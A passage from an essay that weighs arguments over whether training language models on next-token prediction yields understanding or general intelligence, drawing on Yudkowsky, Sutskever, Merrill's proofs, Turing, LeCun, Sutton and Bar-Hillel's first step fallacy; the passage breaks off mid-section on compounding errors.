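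Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. Scientists only have to report how an experiment came out, but a model predicting their text has to foresee the result. A writer may spend days on a passage, while a model gets one forward pass for each token. People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting a particular person's mistakes requires knowing that person very well. A model that writes a mistake may therefore be able to get it right, like an actress who plays someone less clever than herself. He concludes that training a model to lower its loss keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, and that it would be surprising if a network trained this way ended up thinking as humans do.

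The list of primes is also a problem for step (d), because it shows that a model can capture the causes of a text without being able to predict it well. A model could understand exactly how the author made the list and still be unable to predict it, because understanding multiplication doesn't make factoring feasible. A model that did predict the list would be factoring, which the author never did.

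Commenters on LessWrong raised several objections to the post. One called Yudkowsky's claim that the task of GPT training is mathematically harder than being a human a type error. The commenter argued that human brains also predict, that perfectly predicting the signals from a retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, and that the two tasks can't be compared without specifying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitating people can't make a system smarter than they are, and the objection doesn't refute that narrower point.

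Another commenter saw no reason to think that networks of realistic size, trained on realistic amounts of data, could ever predict so well. This is a stronger objection to conclusions about actual systems, because an objective can reward an ability that training never produces. A later reviewer complained that the post confuses the training objective with the mechanism, because it argues that GPTs are trained on a prediction task but concludes that they *are* predictors.

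Sutskever also thinks that a model trained on prediction can surpass human ability, but for a different reason. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate from what it has learned about ordinary people. He believed that prediction brings understanding, but he also thought it quite likely that "this exact paradigm" would not be the form AGI takes.

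### The detective novel

Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the culprit's name comes next. Sutskever argues that predicting the next word requires understanding the story.

The loss formula measures how much that understanding improves prediction. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects, each with a one-token name. A model that guesses gives the right name a probability of 0.1, so its loss on that token is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). A model that has worked out the crime and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats. This is 2.20 nats lower, or about 0.00002 nats per token when averaged over the whole book.

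Sutskever is right that training rewards the solution, and the average understates that reward for two reasons. First, keeping track of who was where and who is lying helps the model predict much of the dialogue, as well as the name at the end. Second, gradient descent adjusts the weights more for tokens the model predicted badly, so a name it gave a probability of 0.1 changes them much more than a comma it gave 0.99.

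But solving the murder is a small part of predicting the book. Suppose that the model's loss averages 2 nats per token, or 200,000 nats for the book. If the model cuts this by 0.1% by fitting the author's punctuation and vocabulary slightly better, it saves 200 nats, about ninety times what it would save by solving the crime. It may also get better at naming the culprit without using the clues. A model that has learned that the culprit is seldom the obvious suspect might give the right name a probability of 0.3, which saves 1.10 nats, half the full saving. Better prediction of culprits is therefore some evidence that a model follows plots, but weaker evidence than the example suggests.

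### Whether the loss falls fast enough

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, breaks the enthusiast's argument into four claims. First, more data and computation will keep lowering the loss. Second, the loss could fall to the entropy of text, the part that is unpredictable even in principle. Third, a model at that floor would have a large fraction of all human abilities, since it could, for example, continue a textbook on étale cohomology as well as its author. Fourth, the loss falls fast enough, at scales people can afford, for such abilities to appear.

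He accepts all of the argument except its claim about speed. The abilities that matter might depend on the last small part of the loss above the floor, as the arithmetic of the detective novel suggests. The argument bears on the near future if ten times as much computation would make models noticeably smarter, but not if that would take 10¹⁰⁰ times as much.

Gwern had raised the same worry. He wrote that the argument felt like a magic trick, and that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. GPT-3 persuaded him otherwise, because it could do things that GPT-2 couldn't. So nostalgebraist asked how much smarter GPT-3 was. On most of the benchmark tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could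 do or the extra size had helped very little, and he didn't think anyone could tell which from the evidence. He had also read tens of thousands of samples from such models. In his experience, larger models' writing made sense for longer, then failed just as badly. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing.

Another blogger, janus, replied that small gains in prediction can produce large gains in ability. Suppose that a task requires 100 tokens in a row without a fatal mistake:

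| Chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each token | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

This is a good answer to the worry about faint rewards, because it shows that an ability needn't grow in proportion to the fall in loss. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from one. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, the computer scientist Yann LeCun uses similar reasoning to argue that long outputs end in nonsense, because each token a model generates takes it slightly further from the human text it trained on and the errors compound. Others replied that people also make mistakes as they work and then go back and fix them, and that a model might do the same.

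In his draft, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be highly useful but banal, that they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. When he published it a few months later, he no longer endorsed all of it, and he added that early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. He was right that the models would be useful but wrong about reasoning. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But developers had trained those systems with a lot of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that a lower prediction loss would have been enough. Their success fits better with a scheme that Gwern described in 2020 as something people might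 soon be discussing, in which a large predictive model is the core of an agent that learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, such as coding.

### Finished text and the work behind it

Steve Newman, a software engineer, gives a different reason for doubt in *Process vs. Product* (2023). Models train on finished novels and working code, but not on the discarded drafts and debugging that led to them. Schools teach children a method for long multiplication rather than showing them thousands of correct products. Newman argues that a model that sees mostly results will struggle with any task that takes a long process of trial and revision. He also cites a Microsoft researcher's estimate that reasoning comes up only once in every twenty or thirty words, which would mean that most of the training signal is about something other than reasoning.

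Newman and Yudkowsky both start from the fact that a person may take days to write what a model has to predict one forward pass at a time. Yudkowsky infers that predicting such text well requires great ability, while Newman infers that training on it can't teach that ability. Both can be right, because training on a task doesn't necessarily teach the ability the task requires.

Newman's contrast is a little too sharp, because the web also contains worked solutions, bug reports and threads in which people find their own mistakes. But much of the process is never recorded. Newman describes a Google tool that learned from the sequence of edits programmers made and built up programs step by step in a natural way. Even its training data didn't include what programmers were thinking when they paused for five minutes between edits.

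His evidence was that GPT-4 failed to multiply 3,523 by 5,573 in ten out of ten attempts. He concluded that language models were a side track on the way to AGI, and that developers would have to train systems on the process of solving problems, perhaps separately for each skill. He also listed ways he might be wrong, including that language models would learn to talk themselves through complex problems, perhaps with the help of suitable training examples.

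Developers have since done something close to this with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which needs no record of how people solved the problems. A current model that writes out its steps or runs a program can easily do Newman's multiplication. He was largely right about what next-token training lacked, but his claim about the side track has held up poorly so far, because developers applied reinforcement learning to language models. Whether imitation leaves out something that this training can't add is a separate dispute.

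### Prediction as compression

Sutskever often describes next-token training as compression, and this is literally true. Arithmetic coding turns any predictive model into a program for compressing files. If the sender and the receiver have the same model, a token to which it gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Likely tokens take up almost no room, and unlikely ones take up more. For example, if a detective novel has eight equally likely suspects, working out who committed the murder before the name appears saves about three bits. The length of the compressed text is the model's total loss in bits, plus a negligible overhead, so a lower loss means a smaller file, although this count leaves out the size of the model itself.

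Sutskever argues that compressing data very well requires extracting all the secrets hidden in it. He cites an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive or negative, even though the network was given no sentiment labels. Prediction did produce a meaningful internal variable in this case, and later researchers have looked for whole world models inside larger networks. But a reviewer's opinion affects words throughout the review, so tracking it improves prediction far more than working out the murderer's name in a detective novel would.

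Much compression needs no understanding. In the comments on his post, nostalgebraist says he can't summarise Alexander Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry because he doesn't understand it, but he can still compress it with gzip, a standard program that shortens files by exploiting repeated strings. He suspects that language models do something similar at a higher level, using patterns they have mastered, such as syntax, to store material they haven't. If so, a model would appear to understand more than it does, and its apparent abilities would depend on how the prompt was worded.

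Gwern quotes figures that show how well simple methods predict text. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of English text and estimated its entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. In 1996 two researchers reached 1.46 bits with a program that counted sequences of characters. Counting had removed more than four fifths of the 8 bits originally used for each character. Gwern concludes that the last bits are the deepest. That may be so, but it also means that a model can compress text very well by ordinary standards before it has to understand much.

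### Proofs about form and meaning

The arguments so far do not settle whether text contains enough information for even a perfect learner to work out what it means. Three papers by William Merrill and colleagues make parts of this question precise.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that tests in code, such as "assert x == 3", give clues about what programs do. They imagine a learner with far more help than this, which can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always get the right answer. To succeed, after finitely many questions it must find a representation of each expression that lets it make all such comparisons correctly without asking more.

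The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and uses that string's place in the order as the expression's meaning. "2+2" and "4" then get the same number. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes.

The learner may fail if an expression's value can depend on context. For example, suppose each programming language in a family has its own secret number M, which may be infinite, and its programs test whether some number n is less than M. The learner asks about 5, then 100, then a million, and the test comes out true each time. M could still be infinite or as low as a million and one, and however many larger numbers also pass the test, the learner can't rule out a finite M.

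This proves that meaning sometimes can't be learned from form, but under severe assumptions. The learner must make no errors across infinitely many cases. If n can't exceed a million, about twenty questions are enough, because each answer can halve the range where M might lie. A learner who ran a finite number of the programs and watched the results would face the same problem, so the obstacle is as much the finite evidence as the restriction to text. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

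A more hopeful result concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if it can't be true unless the other is, as "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with unrealistic speakers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. Everyone who says x believes x. If x entails y, they all believe y too, so they are exactly as likely to say y next as to repeat x. If x doesn't entail y, some of them think y is false and never say it, so they say y next less often than they repeat x. Anyone who knew the probabilities of the texts could therefore work out which sentences entail which, without knowing what any of them are about.

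They then prove a similar result for speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles and balance being informative against being brief. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and $ marks the end of a text. If x entails y, adding y after x tells the listener nothing new, so the probability of adding y, relative to stopping, depends only on the effort of saying y. The same is true of repeating y once it has been said.

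The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are perfect, and that listeners absorb everything they hear, so that repetition is pointless. If the probabilities came from counting sentences instead, Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly GPT-3's training data, to work for four-word sentences, and 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A neural network might generalise from less data, but a low average loss wouldn't guarantee that it had. The test depends on p(yy), the probability of a sentence appearing twice in a row. People rarely write this way, so a model can get that probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss, just as it can when it fails to name the murderer. The test did work better than chance on a simple model trained on simulated Gricean speakers, in an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible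 states of the world.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real language models and natural sentences. It detected entailment well above chance, though imperfectly, across many datasets and models. But the pattern that the theory treats as evidence against entailment was instead associated with entailment. The researchers attribute this reversal to the theory's assumption that writers avoid repeating themselves, since human writers are often redundant. The probabilities of real models therefore carry information about which sentences follow from which, although the original theorem doesn't explain how that information gets there. This is evidence against the claim that models learn nothing about meaning from form. It doesn't answer the octopus argument about reference, because entailment is a relation between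 sentences, and a model could get every entailment about bears right without its word "bear" being connected to any actual bear.

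## The view that understanding is shown by what a system can do

Some philosophers would say that a model understands the word "bear" if it got every inference about bears right and could also translate, summarise and argue about what people write on bears. They regard understanding as a flexible ability, like swimming, and think anything that approximates the ability well enough has it. They therefore reject premise (3) of the sceptical argument, that good reasoning text isn't evidence of understanding.

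### Turing's replacement question

People usually trace this view to Alan Turing, though he made a weaker claim. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game, because he thought answering the original from the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

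Turing calls success in the imitation game a criterion, and it works in only one direction. He accepts that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose. But if a machine can play well, he says, this objection needn't trouble us. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with room for 10⁹ binary digits would leave an average interrogator with at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. In an account for the University of California, Erika Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human.

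The game measures resemblance to people, not competence. A machine that did long sums instantly would give itself away, so a good player has to fake slowness and mistakes. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points to a passage in which Turing comes closer to testing understanding. Turing compares a version of the game without the human rival to an oral examination, which shows whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". A witness whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" should be able to say why "a spring day" wouldn't do. (It wouldn't scan.)

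### Understanding without a further ingredient

Turing thought the question whether machines think was too meaningless to discuss. In *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, Gubelmann (2022) argues directly that a machine could understand language, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about learning to read. A teacher decides that a pupil can read when she gets the words right in many texts she is unlikely to have memorised. Examining her brain wouldn't be a better test, because scientists could only discover which brain processes matter for reading by studying people they already knew could read.

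Gubelmann sets two requirements for understanding language. First, the system must perform genuinely linguistic tasks about as well as people do. A task is genuinely linguistic if nobody can say what counts as success without mentioning language, an idea he takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. An ape performs such a task if it describes a banana, but not if it just presses a button marked "banana" to get one. Second, the system must cope with new texts and, after a little extra training, with new tasks. A program wouldn't understand Chinese if it translated Chinese into English perfectly but could never learn to answer a simple question about a Chinese text.

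On this account, understanding requires nothing beyond the relevant abilities. Someone who works out how to read a binary clock may feel a flash of insight, but she shows that she understands it by telling the time. Likewise, understanding the word "pain" is different from being in pain, and we judge whether people understand the word by how they use it. Gubelmann adds that Bender and Koller's octopus could have given A excellent advice about the bear if it had also listened to a survival expert describing how she fought bears off with sticks.

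Systems can fail Gubelmann's test. In December 2022, models based on BERT scored 91.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 87.1 for people. But a researcher had found that BERT made almost the same predictions for the missing word in "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". Gubelmann concluded that these models were close to understanding language but still made too many mistakes that no competent speaker would make. He also wanted them to switch between tasks as easily as people do in conversation. Current chatbots do this without retraining and seldom misinterpret a simple "not", so his criteria now seem to support the conclusion that they understand language.

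### Taking a system to be intelligent

Rapaport focuses more on the judge than on the machine. He compares a Turing test to a television cooking contest, in which a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that others love. In both cases the verdict depends on the judge's response to the product. The verdict in a Turing test doesn't depend on how the system produced its answers, just as we call colleagues intelligent without checking which of their neurons are firing. He argues that what matters in practice is whether we take a system to be intelligent, because that is when we start to trust it.

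He thinks that language models have convinced credulous judges who merely chat with them, but not skeptical judges who know what to probe for. He denies that current models are intelligent. He lists eighteen features to look for, including plans of the system's own, memory of what people have told it, and concern for truth. He admits that some of his claims about what models lack may already be out of date.

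Some of Rapaport's complaints are about how models work rather than what they output. He grants that models seem to make inferences, but objects that they don't use a reasoning module to do it, which a judge who saw only the output couldn't know. He says that without such a module, a model can infer a falsehood as easily as a truth. A judge could notice the falsehoods, but they should then count against the model whether or not it has the module.

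Rapaport's argument also supports the ability view less than it seems to. He describes a user who pretended to be Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA and came away with a new thought about the play because the program happened to repeat an earlier remark at the right moment. Rapaport says this told us more about the user than about ELIZA. If users' reactions determined whether a program understands, it could gain or lose understanding whenever its audience changed, so the ability view needs abilities that don't depend on those reactions.

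### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal Nature, argue that it does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They judge how much is enough by looking at clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their argument that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way.

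According to Johnson, they divide the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the best models reach the first two tiers and that few people reach the third.

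In many of their replies to objections, they ask whether we would hold the same thing against a person. They answer the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories, and the objection that models lack bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They compare models, which wait for a prompt, to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted. They respond to the complaint that models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year.

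The chess reply is weak. It works for a skill that both players already have, but general intelligence also includes the ability to learn new skills, and the faster learner would probably have an advantage at the next game. The reply about bodies also has a problem, which Daniel Story points out in the comments on Daily Nous. The commentary accuses its critics of a human-centred bias, but it has already defined general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body.

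Chen, Belkin and colleagues also say that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. On this view, having a world model is another ability. Finding out whether a system's correct predictions come from an internal representation of the world requires a different kind of evidence.

### Knowing the law and behaving as if one knew it

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that passing the bar exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law, and that saying it does know the law takes a further inference. He adds that current models don't even behave as if they know it in ways that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth. But someone who thinks that knowledge is an ability can agree that if a model's disregard for truth shows in its work, the exam was too narrow and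 a better test of behaviour would catch the problem.

Salvaggio also calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of intelligence and then judge it by those signs. He has a point, since exam results mean less when a school has drilled its pupils on past papers. But the results still mean something if the questions are new, and if the drilling enables pupils to answer any question on the syllabus, it has taught them the subject.

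He concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, because a program either runs or doesn't. But a legal brief can also be right or wrong about what a statute says, even if checking it takes longer. His more persuasive examples involve experience, as when he asks how well a model would have to function to behave as if it had felt a police baton in its back. Such cases show that it can matter who wrote something, but not that a model can't know the law, since a lawyer can be an expert on police brutality without having suffered it.

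The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know to find the best explanation of that behaviour. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if she knows that the shop may be full of skilful fakes. When a stranger talks sensibly, we think she is intelligent partly because we know she has a human brain.

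Maudlin's objection defeats the simple argument that we must judge machines by the standard we use for people, but it doesn't show that models lack understanding. He says an intelligent system must produce its answers in ways appropriately similar to ours. He admits that we don't know how we produce our answers, so it is hard to say which machines would qualify.

### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

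In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. By that definition, imitating the steps of a person who reasons can itself be reasoning, though they don't think it requires understanding. They think "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of earlier language models but not of models that write out their reasoning, because these models, unlike a parrot, can use what they have written to find a mistake and try another approach. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) argues instead that treating simulated reasoning as real would be a mistake, and compares a model to an actor who portrays grief without feeling any.

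Searle argues that a computer simulating understanding no more understands than a simulated rainstorm gets anyone wet. The comparison fails for addition, because addition is a relation between numbers, and any process that reliably produces the right sums is adding. Reasoning seems more like addition than like a storm, which needs water, or grief, which needs a feeling. If an actor playing a mathematician works out a new proof on stage, he has really proved the theorem.

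But an actor can recite a valid proof from a script without reasoning. The comparison with addition therefore holds only if a model uses its written steps to reach its answer. Suppose it multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answers 408. If someone changed the 68 to 58 and the model then answered 398, it would be using the written steps. If it still answered 408 without mentioning the change, it might only be reciting them.

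Whether simulating understanding produces real understanding depends on which kind we mean. A simulation should have competence and internal models, because these depend on how a system handles information, but it may lack felt experience. Reference may depend on links to things outside the program, in which case a simulation would have it only with those links.

Kempt and Lavie argue that reasoning doesn't require understanding, because people sometimes use rules they don't fully grasp. For example, a child may divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, without knowing why this works. But her ignorance will show when she has to explain the rule or adapt it to a problem. Kempt and Lavie similarly connect models' lack of understanding with brittle performance. The ability view can explain both cases, because the child and the model have a narrow ability and lack a wider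 one.

### A system that only stores answers

Maudlin also revives Block's objection that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. On the ability view, such a table is hard to rule out without looking inside the system. Gubelmann relies on varied texts and tasks, which would expose a pupil who had memorised one book but not a table with a good answer to everything the examiner might ask, in any order. A teacher can rule out memorisation because she knows roughly how much a child can remember, and she knows this from something other than the child's reading.

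Turing's prediction includes such a limit, because his machine could store only 10⁹ binary digits. At the rate Block assumed, a five-minute conversation allows about eight sentences, so the table would need about 10¹²⁰ strings. Turing's machine would therefore have to do something other than look up its answers. But a limit on storage is a fact about how the machine is built, and Block told Dennett that adding a condition like this concedes his point that behavior alone is not enough.

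Rapaport could accept that the table is intelligent, since he says that "donkey work" would be enough if it met all his criteria for intelligence. This is consistent, but few people will want to call a machine intelligent when all it does is look up entries in a list.

Defenders of the ability view could instead add a condition about mechanism, such as that the system must be able to give far more good answers than it could store. Actual language models easily meet this condition. Defenders who added it would have to give up the claim that understanding is nothing more than behaviour, but they could still say that behaviour is good evidence of understanding, which is all they need to reject premise (3).

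The condition excludes the table but not a smaller collection of tricks. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. To support that assumption, he would need to find problems on which both tricks and the models fail, or show that the models' computations are only tricks.

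## The view that approximating text does not lead to AGI

Conclusion (5) of the sceptical argument is that better prediction of text doesn't bring AGI closer. Someone can accept this and still grant that language models understand much of what they read. The researchers who defend the conclusion argue mostly from engineering, mathematics and brain science, and rarely mention the Chinese room. They also mean different things by the claim that language models aren't a step toward AGI.

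### Insufficient, a dead end, or no evidence

Some people who hold this view mean that next-token training won't produce AGI by itself, however much text and computation developers use. Others mean that the first AGI won't contain a language model or be developed from one. Still others mean that the achievements of language models are no evidence of how close AGI is, whatever part the models eventually play in it.

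The history of flight shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. No glider could take off from level ground under its own power, so better gliders alone were not enough for powered flight. But gliders weren't a dead end, because the Wright brothers learned to control an aircraft by flying them and then added an engine in 1903. Someone who watched a good glider flight in 1895 would have learned little about when a light enough engine would exist.

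Showing that approximating text is insufficient for AGI does not establish conclusion (5), because improving a part that AGI will need is still progress. Insufficiency is also the least disputed claim. Even Sutskever thought it quite likely that AGI would take a different form.

### Who claims what

The claim that language models are a dead end for AGI usually comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated it in July 2026. He accepts that language models are getting very good at writing code and will have many uses, but he told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

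LeCun was milder at a conference in June. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he said that building better language models could be one path, but "it's kind of a slow way". That is much easier to defend than calling them a dead end. His new company has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative, so he has a stake in the answer, as do the companies he criticises.

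LeCun's alternative is a system that learns from video and other sensor data, predicts the consequences of its possible actions and picks the best one. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong* (2026) identifies his preferred design as V-JEPA. This design also learns by prediction, so LeCun objects to predicting words rather than to prediction in general. V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part of a video and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf.

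He often supports this with some arithmetic about small children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, she has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. But most of the child's data is repetitive, because one second of looking at a kitchen is much like the next. Children born blind get none of this data and still grow up with general intelligence, which shows that counting bytes is a poor way to measure what a learner needs. Their case doesn't show that text is enough, though, because they still have hearing, touch and a body.

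In its report on the future of AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that text is enough. It argues that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they assume everyone shares, and that an agent that only observes can't learn how to act. An agent with a body can test its ideas about causes, for example by pushing a cup off a table to see what happens. However, AAAI adds that a body is sufficient for this ability but not strictly necessary.

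Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and another Turing Award winner, also considers language models a dead end, but for a different reason. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent system needs to learn to predict what will happen. He argued that the model has no goal in the world, so it can't learn from what happens that it was wrong. Patel suggested that a language model might still be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed because he thinks that without a goal, no output is right or wrong, so what the model has learned doesn't count as knowledge.

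Sutton's answer seems too strong. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a model that predicts scientists' reports has to predict their results, even if only through the scientists' words. The systems that reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad began as language models and then learned from rewarded attempts. Their success is hard to explain if the text gave them no useful start.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a weaker claim than LeCun and Sutton, with whom he is often grouped. In his Communications of the ACM article, he says AGI should combine human adaptiveness with the brute force of computers. He denies that language models are a direct route to such a system, but a language model could still be one part of it. He expects progress to come from combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and variables like those in ordinary programs. Other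 sceptics focus on learning. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and Steven Byrnes argues that imitation can't teach a system to keep learning.

People who say such doubts are widespread usually cite a survey of AI researchers for the AAAI report. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing AI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The headline mentions language models, but the question was about scaling current approaches in general. Someone who expects AGI to be a language model plus one new idea could have answered "very unlikely". The result therefore supports the view that scaling is not enough, but it doesn't show whether respondents think language models are a dead end. More than 60% also thought that a system approaching human-like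 reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, which is closer to Marcus's view than to LeCun's.

The survey had 475 participants, about two thirds of them academics. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before the Olympiad results. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on AI systems with bodies, and AAAI warns that this group was self-selected. The same caution probably applies to the 76% figure.

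### The first step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early researcher in machine translation, made the classic argument that partial success at a task is not evidence that full success is near. He had become convinced that the computers of his day could not produce high-quality translations, and he thought his colleagues were making a general mistake about progress. When a computer first manages to do something badly, people assume that doing it well only takes more work. Bar-Hillel held that going from not doing something to doing it badly is usually a much shorter step than going from doing it badly to doing it well.

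Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes how Bar-Hillel tried to illustrate this in 1967. He planned to say in a talk that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well may be unable to play the rest. The day before the talk, Seymour Papert of MIT announced that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told his audience that he seemed to have been wrong.

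Later Bar-Hillel went to MIT and played the program himself. It made standard moves within a second or so until the tenth move, when he deliberately played something no expert would recommend. The program ran for a minute and a half and then made such a terrible move that he was clearly going to win.

Bar-Hillel had found that the program was weak once it left the standard openings, but this didn't show that the method would stay weak. Greenblatt's program combined stored openings with a search through possible continuations. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue did the same on a vastly larger scale and beat the world champion, so in chess the early work was a first step toward beating the best human players.

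The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the term "first step fallacy" well known and took the argument further. In the 1970s he complained that Bar-Hillel was too generous in questioning only how far away the goal was, when the AI programs of the time might be leading somewhere else. In a 2012 paper on the history of first step fallacies, he compared the researchers to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

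The claim that approximating text is a dead end needs an independent reason to think that the approach will stop short of AGI. Dreyfus's reason was that people see at once what matters in a situation, and he could see no way for a program following rules to do so. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists. The charge is logically fair. Dreyfus was still right that the hand-written programs of the 1960s wouldn't generalise as their makers expected, but most current systems work quite differently.

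Early success is evidence that a method will reach its goal if such success is less likely when the method will eventually fail. The climber on the hill gains height at the same rate whether or not hills reach the sky, so her progress is no evidence that they do. Six good opening moves are weak evidence that a chess program can play well, because a program that had only stored those moves would play them too. A good reply to Bar-Hillel's strange tenth move would have been much stronger evidence.

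By this standard, the most informative successes of language models are those that sceptics had said the method couldn't achieve, such as advice about an angry bear and Steve Newman's multiplication. These successes are evidence against the particular obstacles the sceptics had in mind. They are much weaker evidence about obstacles that nobody has tested yet, and no evidence about how many of those there are.

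Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from an online course, apply Bar-Hillel's idea to language models. They mock the attitude that models can't do maths yet but will only get better. Their examples date from early 2025, and the Olympiad results came that summer, so on maths the optimists were right. But Bergstrom and West also expect two other problems: models will go on failing in rare situations that their training data doesn't cover, and human writing will run short, so models will increasingly train on text by other models.

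People who hold this view compare training models on other models' output to photocopying a page, then copying the copy, until after a hundred rounds the text is unreadable. Models that researchers trained repeatedly on earlier models' output did deteriorate in roughly this way. Unlike photocopying, though, training can include a program that checks answers, which adds information. If a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a checker keeps the thirty valid ones, the next model trains on better proofs than its predecessor usually wrote. This helps only where somebody has a reliable checker, and nobody has one for novels or legal advice.

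### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known technical argument, that errors compound as a model writes, rests on the same calculation as janus's table. With independent errors at a rate of ε per step, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

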